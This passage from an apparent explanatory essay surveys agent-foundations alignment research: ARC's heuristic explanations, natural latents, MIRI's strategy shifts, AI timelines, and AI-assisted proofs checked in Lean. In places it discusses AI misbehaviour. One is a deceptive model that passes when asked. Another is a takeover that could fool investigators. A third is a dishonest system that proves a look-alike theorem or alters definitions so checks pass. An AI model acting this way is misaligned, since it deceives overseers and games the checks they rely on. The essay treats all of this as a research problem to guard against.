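These gains are for networks with random weights, where the presumption of independence should work best. Training adds structure to the weights, and the method then has no good guarantees. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to copy another, this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They don't know whether any such method can match sampling on very deep or narrow networks, even with random weights. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC reported that earlier methods that use a model's internals beat naive sampling, before the team turned to simpler random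 networks.

### Doubts from people close to ARC

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the work rests on two bets: that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, to which he gives less than even odds. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He added in a reply to readers that ARC can't yet fully explain "even the simplest networks", by which he meant very small ones trained on simple tasks.

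David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left "very skeptical of the viability" of its agenda. One of his objections in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that some facts have no explanation inside a network. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because people write it that way, and an explanation has to treat this as a brute fact about the data. But if the method allows brute facts, it might also allow "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to". That fact needs explaining, because it would also be true of a deceptive model.

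ARC replied in 2026 that the plan has changed. The method must now explain everything that follows from computation alone, such as how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chances against a given opponent. It may leave facts unexplained only if they are about outside data, and those facts should preferably be simple. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model. The change makes the goal clearer and easier to test, but ARC has not tested this part of the plan. One ARC researcher conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use of the method in alignment can avoid the question.

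A reader of *Returning to ARC* raised another objection, that an explanation of a system's weights doesn't contain what a person meant or what happened in the world, and whether the system served that person's intentions depends on both. ARC's method would never report that a model "is trying to take over". Christiano suggests using it to estimate the probability that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong, which should jump if the model starts a takeover. He admits that this fails if the takeover would also fool the investigators, the same problem that makes it hard to elicit a model's latent knowledge.

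One reader of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* thought ARC's ideas were good but asked for a less ambitious and more collaborative version of the agenda, which would improve the assumptions that other researchers make when they analyse networks. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda so far.

### Natural latents

ARC's explanations may be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. Wentworth and Lorell hope that at least some of what a network learns will match human concepts. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts, because those concepts summarise the information that many parts of the world have in common.

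They have made part of this idea precise. Take two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A hidden variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ tell us nothing more about each other.
- **Redundancy.** Either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

Suppose a bent coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and someone tosses it 2,000 times. Let $X_1$ be the first 1,000 results and $X_2$ the rest. From either half alone, we can be almost certain which kind of coin it is. Once we know the kind, the first half doesn't help us predict the second. So the kind of coin is very nearly a natural latent.

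Some pairs of variables have no natural latent. Suppose two bits are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and agree 90% of the time. The only quantity that can be worked out with certainty from the first bit alone and also from the second alone is a constant, which doesn't account for their agreement.

The main theorem is that if $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation and another variable $\Lambda'$ satisfies redundancy, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. The proof is short. Anyone can work out $\Lambda'$ from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone. Given $\Lambda$, however, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and two independent things can both reveal the same fact only if that fact is already settled. The result also holds approximately, since

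$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

$H$ measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, and $I$ measures how many bits $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share. If each term on the right is 0.01 bits, at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ remain.

Suppose the designer who wants diamonds and an AI system make the same predictions about the observable world but use different hidden variables. If her concept satisfies redundancy and the system's variables satisfy mediation, her concept must be a function of the system's variables, however strange the system's physics. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell showed that, without further assumptions, these are the most general conditions that guarantee such a translation.

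The theorem shows that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. Nobody has a reliable way to read a trained network's hidden variables off its weights or to choose the right $X_1$ and $X_2$. A highly capable system would also predict much better than its designer, so the assumption of equal predictions would fail. Some concepts that people care about may not be natural in this sense. Thousands of fragments of a diamond each show what it is made of, but it is much less clear that separate pieces of evidence would each show whether someone gave free consent.

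### Theorems about the structure of agents

In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair suggests that a process that succeeds in many different worlds would have to work out which world it is in and act accordingly, and he asks how to prove this. A proof would support one of the main assumptions in arguments about AI risk, that a highly capable system will contain agent-like machinery.

There are partial results. In 2021 Wentworth considered a system that observes something, stores a note, and only later learns which task it must do. He proved that if the possible tasks are varied enough, the shortest note that never reduces the system's reward contains the probabilities it should assign to every hidden state of the world. Richens and Everitt's theorem similarly shows how to recover a causal model from an agent's choices.

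Both results describe the information a system must have, not how it is arranged. A lookup table could list the best action for every possible history without containing anything that looks like a model or a plan. After 20 yes-or-no observations, such a table needs about a million entries, and after 100 it needs more than $10^{30}$. A useful theorem would therefore have to show that any successful, reasonably small system must contain something like a model and a search, which nobody has proved in general.

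Dovetail, the group Altair founded, makes this part of a larger plan in *Our research agenda*. The group wants to turn conceptual arguments about existential risk into theorems, and to find features of a system's design that make it safe, such as an optimiser whose effects stay within a limited domain, rather than to prove that particular systems are safe. Dovetail acknowledges that its problems "do not come with well-defined success criteria", because part of the work is to find definitions that researchers will accept. That makes them less tractable, in the first sense of the word, than ARC's problems, which come with a number to beat.

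### What happens to the older problems

Each agenda makes progress partly by leaving something out.

| Older problem | Kosoy | ARC | Wentworth and Lorell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about a world that contains the learner | Main target, with bounds for simple worlds | Avoids it by studying the network from outside | Assume that both agents already predict well |
| Trusting a smarter successor | Avoids the Löbian obstacle, but a bad successor is a trap | Offers no guarantee about systems that an AI builds | Do not address it |
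| Finding the diamond in the system's model | Defines values over computations in the universe | Estimates the chance of events that someone else defines | Main target, solved in theory for natural latents |
| Inferring what people value | Proposes a rule, so far untested | Leaves it to a catastrophe detector | Leave it for later |

The second row matters most for a system that improves itself. A regret bound doesn't require an agent to prove anything about its own reasoning, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle. But an agent that replaces itself with a bad successor can't undo the mistake, and the usual bounds don't cover such mistakes. In its reply to Matolcsi, ARC states explicitly that an aligned AI might still fail to align the systems it builds. None of the agendas focuses on combining many people's preferences.

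### Resolution's portfolio

Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 as Sequent, proposes to use partial success in one area to fill gaps in another. Its founders come from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. This theory relates what a network learns to the geometry of its loss function.

For example, learning theory might show whether training reaches the honest strategies that the theorems about debate describe. Resolution aims to prove that a training method becomes tolerably safe as time and data increase, under assumptions about the training process, and to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. It is not trying to prove that neural networks are safe. Like the guarantees for logical induction, its theorems might establish little about any particular finite amount of training.

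Resolution plans to cover debate, learning theory, heuristic arguments and agent foundations, and to automate much of the research. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes funding of \$108 million, and another \$52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that the organisation was approaching 30 staff within its first couple of months. The founders say they are trying many approaches because they know of no single one that is highly likely to succeed.

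In September 2026, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman and Andrew Critch founded a separate effort, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, with an initial \$10 million from Coefficient Giving. According to Jackson's *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, the institute is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, physics and computer science, and its first research semester starts in January 2027.

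## Whether the programme can finish in time

By the time Resolution and the Mathematical AI Safety Institute began hiring, MIRI, which had started the programme, no longer expected anyone to finish it. Its leaders still thought the problems were real, but they doubted that researchers could solve them before someone built a system that made the answers urgent.

### MIRI's changes of strategy

Agent foundations became MIRI's main focus in 2013. In 2017, by MIRI's own account, its leaders grew more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they began a second, engineering-heavy line of research. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), this research aimed to find new foundations for AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network by many small adjustments. MIRI kept most of this work private, so outsiders can't judge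 it.

In that update Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether to blame the way they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. Slow progress was part of the reason. Soares argued that alignment research has a deadline, and that people should give up on a project that is moving too slowly to meet it and try something else.

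This verdict was about the 2017 project, not agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale. The same update lists infra-Bayesianism among the most interesting public work of 2020.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it thought the alignment field was "very unlikely" to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Its new priority was to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI thought this was also very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. It changed its priority partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and partly because policymakers and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it had predicted.

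The statement includes a dissent by Lisa Thiergart, a staff member. She agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength in the longer run. She wanted it to do technical work that would support regulation, such as safety standards, and to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks. She expected more from influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

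MIRI's agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to continue their research independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time. One reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop supporting research that the pause was supposed to make time for. MIRI replied that its leaders didn't have enough hope in this particular research, although the person replying was glad it existed. In a later discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal, an employee said that, in their personal opinion, the team had been a "slam dunk at the time" and had produced ideas that many researchers now rely on. The employee also thought that the failed research push had been the right bet, but that it had produced essentially nothing.

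By the end of 2025, MIRI had about seven people working full time on communications and planned to hire more (MIRI, 2025). In 2026, it holds that alignment is not on track and that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until researchers have solved alignment.

### Work that more people can't speed up

Soares has argued that adding researchers to the same alignment programme doesn't help much, because some of the work has to happen in order. He illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose that aligning a powerful system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into pieces that many people can work on at once, each taking five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, however many people join in. With $n$ researchers, the whole job takes at least

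$$\max\left(25,\ \frac{1000}{n}\right) \text{ years.}$$

Forty researchers could finish the programme in 25 years, and 4,000 would be no faster. If powerful AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer leaves the programme a year too little, even if all of the other 900 person-years of work get done in exchange.

Soares thinks theoretical work may often require someone to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts, as Einstein did for general relativity and Grothendieck did for algebraic geometry. Sometimes the new concepts have to come from a later generation that learned the old, half-right ones early enough to see what was wrong with them. If alignment needs three rounds of such rebuilding, a rush of talented people in the final five years will be too late.

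He guesses that research in the style of agent foundations won't work, but he would still like many more people to try it. He objects to research that speeds up AI in return for progress on the parts of alignment that people could have done in parallel anyway.

Kosoy disagrees about her own agenda. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she says that it has a variety of problems people can already work on in parallel, and that she plans to put considerable effort into recruiting them. She is fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution, but finds it much harder to say whether it will do so in time.

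Both of them could be right. Although nine tenths of the work in Soares's example can be done in parallel, the total time still depends on the longest chain of steps. The history of these problems suggests that some chains are long. The Löbian obstacle still had no full solution twelve years after Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named it, and infra-Bayesianism took five years to reach general regret bounds. But logical induction appeared less than two years after the 2014 agenda asked for something like it. Few people worked on any of these problems, so it is hard to tell whether the slow ones were delayed by the shortage of researchers or by steps that had to happen in order.

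### Too many philosophical questions

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has argued since at least 2013 that safe AI depends on philosophy that nobody knows how to finish. MIRI was then considering a plan in which a small team would build a safe superintelligence itself. Dai objected that the design would contain answers to many philosophical questions, and that those answers might become permanent. Philosophers often make progress, but they have almost never settled a major question so well that nobody expects to revise the answer. He didn't see how one team could become confident that it had settled many such questions.

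People who disagreed with Dai pointed to Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction as philosophical ideas made mathematically precise. Dai replied that both had looked very good and then turned out to be incomplete. MIRI's own agenda describes gaps in both, which supports his reply.

In 2019, Dai listed some ways things could still go well. People might solve the important philosophical problems in advance, or understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program it into a machine. AI systems might learn to do philosophy from people. Or everyone might agree to stop at some safe point and take as long as they needed to think. In 2025, he added that alignment researchers had inherited too much confidence from Yudkowsky. Many of them believed that philosophers disagree because they aren't very good at their jobs, whereas Dai thinks it's because the problems are hard. He compared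 AI companies that employ almost no philosophers to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists.

Kosoy answers that philosophers lacked the right tools. She thinks researchers can use theoretical computer science to restate philosophical problems in a tractable form. Another reader objected that such restatements tend to remove whatever made people care about the problem.

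Mathematics seems to help more when people broadly agree on what a good answer would look like. Logical induction gave a precise and useful answer to an old question about uncertainty, but in population ethics, precision led to Arrhenius's impossibility theorem rather than agreement.

People may also be able to postpone many of the questions. In the discussion of the 2024 statement, a reply on behalf of MIRI said that if AI were easy to use for concrete tasks, the priority would be to use it to stop anyone else from destroying the world, after which people could deal with subtle moral questions more slowly. Fewer problems would then have a deadline, but corrigibility and limiting side effects would still be among them. The reply also said that people are very unlikely to be able to control the first superintelligent systems.

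Dai is less certain than MIRI that alignment will fail, but he is not much more optimistic overall. In the same discussion, he put the chance of losing most of the future's potential value through failed alignment at about 50%, and the chance of losing it even if alignment succeeds at about 50% as well, which implies a total chance of about 75%. He recalled thinking in 2011 that MIRI was overconfident that it could quickly build a safe AI, and said it was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment is.

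### Problems that are ill defined or resist proof

A LessWrong discussion from September 2026, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, began when a mathematician reported that colleagues were leaving for AI companies without having heard the basic arguments about extinction. Some readers suggested giving them alignment problems to work on. One commenter replied that many of these problems are "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable", and a self-described working mathematician who sometimes thinks about them agreed.

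The reply gave two reasons. Programs are so complicated and varied that most questions about them are too hard to answer, and progress in computability theory comes from areas with more structure. Agent foundations has relied on proofs about programs from the beginning, including in its work on how an agent can trust its successors. Logical counterfactuals have a different problem. They describe something that doesn't exist, so someone has to decide on philosophical grounds what properties they should have before anyone can prove a theorem about them.

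The difficulty of proving things about programs is the weaker objection, because researchers can often choose which programs to work with. Barasz and colleagues, for example, designed FairBot so they could prove how it would behave.

The complaint that the problems are ill defined is harder to answer. Dovetail says much the same about its own problems. According to the reply in the discussion, which did not rule out progress, the problems need to become precise enough to work on without losing their relevance to AI. That has proved difficult, and the newer agendas became more precise partly by leaving out some of what MIRI originally wanted to know.

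Another participant had just released more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas. Claude and GPT had generated them while the participant was writing a survey for mathematicians. The list might help with the shortage of problems to work on, but it does less to show that solving them would make AI safe, which is harder to check.

### Few attempts so far

A reader of MIRI's 2024 statement thought it was too early to draw such conclusions. The reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. If they had all started from the wrong concepts, their lack of success would be weak evidence about whether the problem is solvable. The reader thought people could solve technical alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years and perhaps much sooner.

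The reader's main example was the ether, a substance that physicists in the late nineteenth century thought carried light and spent decades looking for. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the main ideas of special relativity, but they never gave up the old notions of space and time. Einstein did, and a problem that had seemed intractable suddenly made sense. The reader also mentioned Newton and Darwin, and concluded that the field needs more people with different assumptions. The growing push towards policy and established agendas worried the reader.

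This is a good reason not to treat the slow progress since 2013 as proof that the problem is too hard. It also affects each of the other arguments, because a better concept might shorten a chain of steps, remove a philosophical question or make an ill-defined problem precise.

The history is weaker evidence that it will happen soon, because the examples are all successes. Einstein also had precise equations and experiments that had failed to find the ether. Nobody has an experiment that would show a theorist that a definition of logical counterfactuals is wrong. Even people who want more research don't agree that adding researchers would help. In the 2026 discussion, one participant who had been out of the field for a couple of years estimated that three times all the alignment research of the past two decades wouldn't come close to a solution. This participant also doubted that directing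 newcomers to the parts that matter was feasible, since few people seem willing to spend years on a question without resolving it.

### Whether the theories are needed at all

All these arguments assume that the missing theories matter. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, questioned this in 2016 after asking outside researchers to review some of MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda. More tentatively, it thought the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it might fund. It compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still gave MIRI \$500,000.

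Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, published his own assessment in 2017. He thought it unlikely that theories of ideal reasoning would apply to the systems people would actually build, and noted that few AI researchers supported the approach. He was more hopeful about systems that learn to reason from people. Humans make reasonable decisions without a formal theory of logical uncertainty, so a system that reasoned like a careful human might not need one either.

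*Logical Induction* soon gave MIRI a better answer to the complaint about its output. After a machine-learning researcher reviewed the paper very positively, Open Philanthropy made MIRI a much larger grant in 2017, worth \$3.75 million over three years. But a theorem can be good without being needed to make AI safe, and to argue that its work was needed, MIRI still relied on the chess analogy from its 2014 agenda.

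The language models companies have built since then look more like the systems Dewey had in mind. They learned largely from human writing, and their developers didn't need to solve any of the fourteen technical problems to make them useful. Readers discussing MIRI's fundraising appeal quoted Clara Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. She objected that MIRI's argument had hardly changed although the technology had, and she thought that training on human text, which contains human values and ways of thinking, might count against the argument.

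A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on a particular kind of AI. On this view, a system powerful enough to end all wars would be very hard to make safe even if people had built every part and understood how it worked. Developers have even less reason for confidence with neural networks, which they train instead of designing piece by piece.

So far, the evidence favours Dewey on how capable systems get built. It doesn't yet settle MIRI's main worry, which is whether a system that learned from people will stay safe once it is much more capable than they are. If Dewey is also right about that, it won't matter much whether anyone finishes the theories in time.

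### How much time there is

Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability differ by decades, partly because they refer to different levels. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI), as defined in an online forecasting question, would arrive. The median estimate was nine years, and one person said 52 years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the whole programming staff of a leading AI project. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

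| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI researchers, 2023 | AGI, as an online forecasting question defines it | About 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026 | AI that can replace an AI project's programmers | Around the end of this decade |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

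The gap of about twenty years between the two 2026 forecasts is therefore partly due to their covering different events. A system could replace programmers long before it could replace every judge, architect and diplomat. But people who expect automated programmers soon often expect them to speed up the rest of AI research, in which case the later event would follow quickly. The experts' date is also conditional on AGI arriving this century, to which they gave a median chance of 80%, so their answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

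The important date for alignment is when someone builds a system that people could not control without the missing theories, and none of these forecasts is about that event. An automated coder might still be weak enough to control, and a system might become dangerous before it outperformed professionals at every job.

The answer depends heavily on which forecast of AI is used. If the longest chain of research takes 25 years from now, as in Soares's example, it will end in 2051, a year after the experts' median, so a modest delay in AI could be enough. If automated programmers arrive around 2030 and much more powerful systems follow soon afterwards, the same research would finish about twenty years too late. A solution within ten years of January 2024, as the reader hoped, would arrive by 2034, well before 2050 but perhaps not before the first very powerful systems. Nobody has good evidence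 for any of these research times, so more accurate forecasts of AI would not settle the question on their own.

### What people conclude from this

The most direct response to a shortage of time is to slow AI down. In 2024, MIRI said its objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. If governments won't agree to that yet, it wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose terms for a halt that would let people keep using safe existing AI systems.

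A halt would not solve the mathematical problems, however. Kosoy supports restrictions on superintelligence but points out that even a very successful policy would only provide more time, and that the solution would still have to come from technical research. If a halt might end after ten years, research that requires 25 years of dependent steps needs to start well before the halt does.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produces. Several participants in the 2026 discussion also recommended that mathematicians help with enhancement. It is attractive partly because success would be easier to recognise, since it is fairly clear whether someone has become better at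 mathematics, while regulators may struggle to tell when an AI system is safe enough to build.

But enhancing human intelligence might take longer than alignment. One reader of MIRI's statement expected embryo selection to take decades or generations. Another replied that known genetic variants could already raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, but would probably raise an adult's by much less. Even if that is right, a child born in 2028 would not turn 25 until 2053. Enhancing adults or copying minds might be faster, but nobody can do either yet. One reader also warned that whoever owned the computer running a copied mind would have absolute power over it. Without a quick method for adults, this plan depends on a halt lasting decades.

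People who don't expect a long halt, or who think the older theories are unnecessary, have more reason to work on methods that could apply to systems like today's. Dewey favoured learning from people, and Thiergart wanted research that could inform safety standards within a year or two. In the 2026 discussion, other participants suggested that mathematicians join ARC or Resolution. These groups may also run out of time, and Christiano himself thinks ARC will probably miss its most ambitious goals. But some of their results, such as a better estimate of how often a model will fail or a debate method that catches more errors, could help developers sooner, even if nobody completes the general theory.

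## Whether AI systems can do the missing mathematics

Estimates of how long the research will take usually assume that people will do it, but that assumption is now much less safe. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. If an AI system can help prove it, one might also help finish the theories that MIRI no longer expects anyone to finish in time.

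### What the systems have proved

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls the six months leading up to the proof the craziest in the history of mathematics. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten more results, some in complexity theory, the field that includes research on AI debate. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. In October, it released 722 manuscripts at once.

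Mathematicians can trust some of these results without reading the proofs because a small program called the kernel checks every step. The proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

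Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long. Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked it independently on the day it came out. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers \$1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

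People contributed very different amounts to these results. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Claude then supplied key steps that Alpöge can't yet fully explain. By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that almost all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt.

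### How often they succeed

A list of successes doesn't show how often the systems fail, and companies tend not to announce failures. They also often don't disclose what the attempts cost or how much human experts helped, and it can be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. The mathematician Terence Tao raised these problems in a 2026 lecture, and Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) designed a test in *FrontierMath Erdős* to address most of them.

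Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each AI system got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of \$300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. In the first run, reported in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none.

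Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the test, then gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts. Astra solved three more problems, bringing its total to five. One of the five was easy for Astra, which solved it in all six attempts for \$47 to \$271 each. But all 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed, and the five solutions took over \$220,000 of computing, an average of about \$44,000 each.

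These scores probably understate what the systems can do, because translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than finding it. OpenAI's proof from May takes up 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Progress has also been quick. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them. Before these results, attention had focused on competition problems, which have known answers. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

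International Business Times Australia reported that, for the October release, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, sorted into 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, the success rate was roughly one in eleven. Some of the results may be wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that spoiled three of the papers. OpenAI also corrected 14 others, and a company representative said it had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

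AI systems can now solve some open problems that specialists have tried and failed to solve, but nobody can count on them to solve any particular one. They would still be a great help to alignment theorists with a long list of precisely stated problems, though many of the problems in alignment theory are not precisely stated.

### Proving a statement and choosing one

Mathematicians had already posed the Riemann Hypothesis and the Erdős problems, and in most cases they knew exactly what would count as an answer. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an exception from an earlier project. In that project, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine.

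Erdős stated one problem in terms of "density", roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. For some sets, this share never settles on one value as one counts higher, so mathematicians also use upper density, the highest level the share keeps returning to, and lower density, the lowest such level. The AI system disproved the conjecture for ordinary density and proved it for upper density, but the version with lower density is still open, so whether the system solved the problem depends on which density Erdős meant.

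The three kinds of density at least have definitions, but researchers don't agree on one for logical counterfactuals, so an AI system has no statement to prove. *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (Critch, 2016) puts a task of this kind, "Defining logical control", first on a list for mathematicians.

The problems from earlier in this debate vary a lot in how much a machine proof could settle.

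| Problem | What researchers have now | What a machine proof could settle |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's no-coincidence conjecture | A precise statement | Whether the short explanations exist |
| A faster estimator for AI debate | A precise goal, but no agreed list of natural assumptions | Whether a particular assumption is enough |
| The Löbian obstacle | Partial solutions, and disagreement about what is missing | Whether a new construction avoids the known paradoxes |
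| Logical counterfactuals | Examples of bad answers, but no accepted definition | Whether a proposed definition gives one of those bad answers |
| Domesticity | No definition of a small effect | Whether a proposed definition allows an obviously large one |

The last two rows show that AI systems could be useful even without a finished definition. If a theorist proposes a new account of logical counterfactuals, a system might prove within a day that the account makes an agent take \$5 when it could have had \$10. Theorists have no experiments to rely on, so they need fast counterexamples, which AI systems are good at finding. Two of Astra's five solutions to the Erdős problems were disproofs.

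But a definition can pass every test anyone thinks of and still leave out something that matters. Someone also has to decide which consequences are unacceptable, and experts don't always agree, for example about paying blackmailers.

A long proof needs its own definitions, so perhaps a system that can prove the Riemann Hypothesis can also invent the concepts that alignment needs. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need new mathematics or a new connection between fields. It is too early to say whether this proof contains either. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that it "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years", which suggests that at least much of it combines existing ideas.

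Even if the proof contains new concepts, the system could tell whether they were useful by whether they helped prove the theorem. But a definition of a harmful side effect has to match something outside mathematics, and no proof can show that it does.

### What researchers find when they use these systems

There is little direct evidence on whether AI systems can do alignment theory. In a 2026 online discussion, one small group working on agent foundations said it tried to hand work to language models about once a day. The group found them most useful as an improved search engine, for finding known facts relevant to its problem. Occasionally they completed a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. They also sped up the group's coding dramatically. For anything novel, the group said, they were "almost always useless", because they produced relevant-sounding words that didn't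 make sense together.

Someone then asked whether two newer models, Fable and Sol, were any different. The questioner had seen no significant difference but admitted they had become lazy about testing. The respondent said it was too early to tell because tests of both models were still under way, but that both were definitely better at what earlier models already did fairly well.

This account fits the distinction between proving a statement and choosing one, but it rests on a few people's impressions, not a controlled test. The models were also weaker than those behind the most impressive results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of Epoch's 68 problems. Past predictions about the limits of AI mathematics have proved unreliable. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050.

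Success at automating machine-learning research would not settle whether AI systems can do the missing mathematics either. If researchers gave AI agents the question behind an unpublished paper, and the agents did all the engineering and got the right answer, that would be little evidence that they could do foundational theory. People had already chosen the question, and the agents could run experiments to answer it, but no such experiment exists for logical counterfactuals.

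AI systems have also helped to write down problems for others to solve. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a participant announced 100 pages of open problems. These are part of Math for AI Safety, a project by the mathematician Lionel Levine, who made them public so that people could work on them together. He calls the project very much a work in progress.

Levine's collection may be a better test of AI-written theory than the unit-distance proof was. If mathematicians solve some of the problems and safety researchers use the answers, that will be evidence that AI systems can pick worthwhile questions. If the answers are correct but useless, that will suggest that good questions are still what is lacking. The collection is too new to provide evidence either way.

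### Checking that it is the right theorem

Soares and Fallenstein chose their research problems in 2014 partly because they thought it unsafe to leave those problems to machines. The proof assistant Lean weakens this concern for any problem with a formal statement, because its kernel can catch a faulty proof even from an untrusted AI.

A dishonest system could prove a theorem that only resembles the target, or change a definition used in the statement so that the theorem becomes trivial. To guard against both, Epoch used a program called Comparator, which accepts a proof only if its statement and every definition the statement depends on are identical to a trusted copy.

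People still have to write the trusted copy of the statement. For the Riemann Hypothesis, that copy was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) says Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, so the result probably holds. But a reader who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof would have been trusting an argument that nobody had checked.

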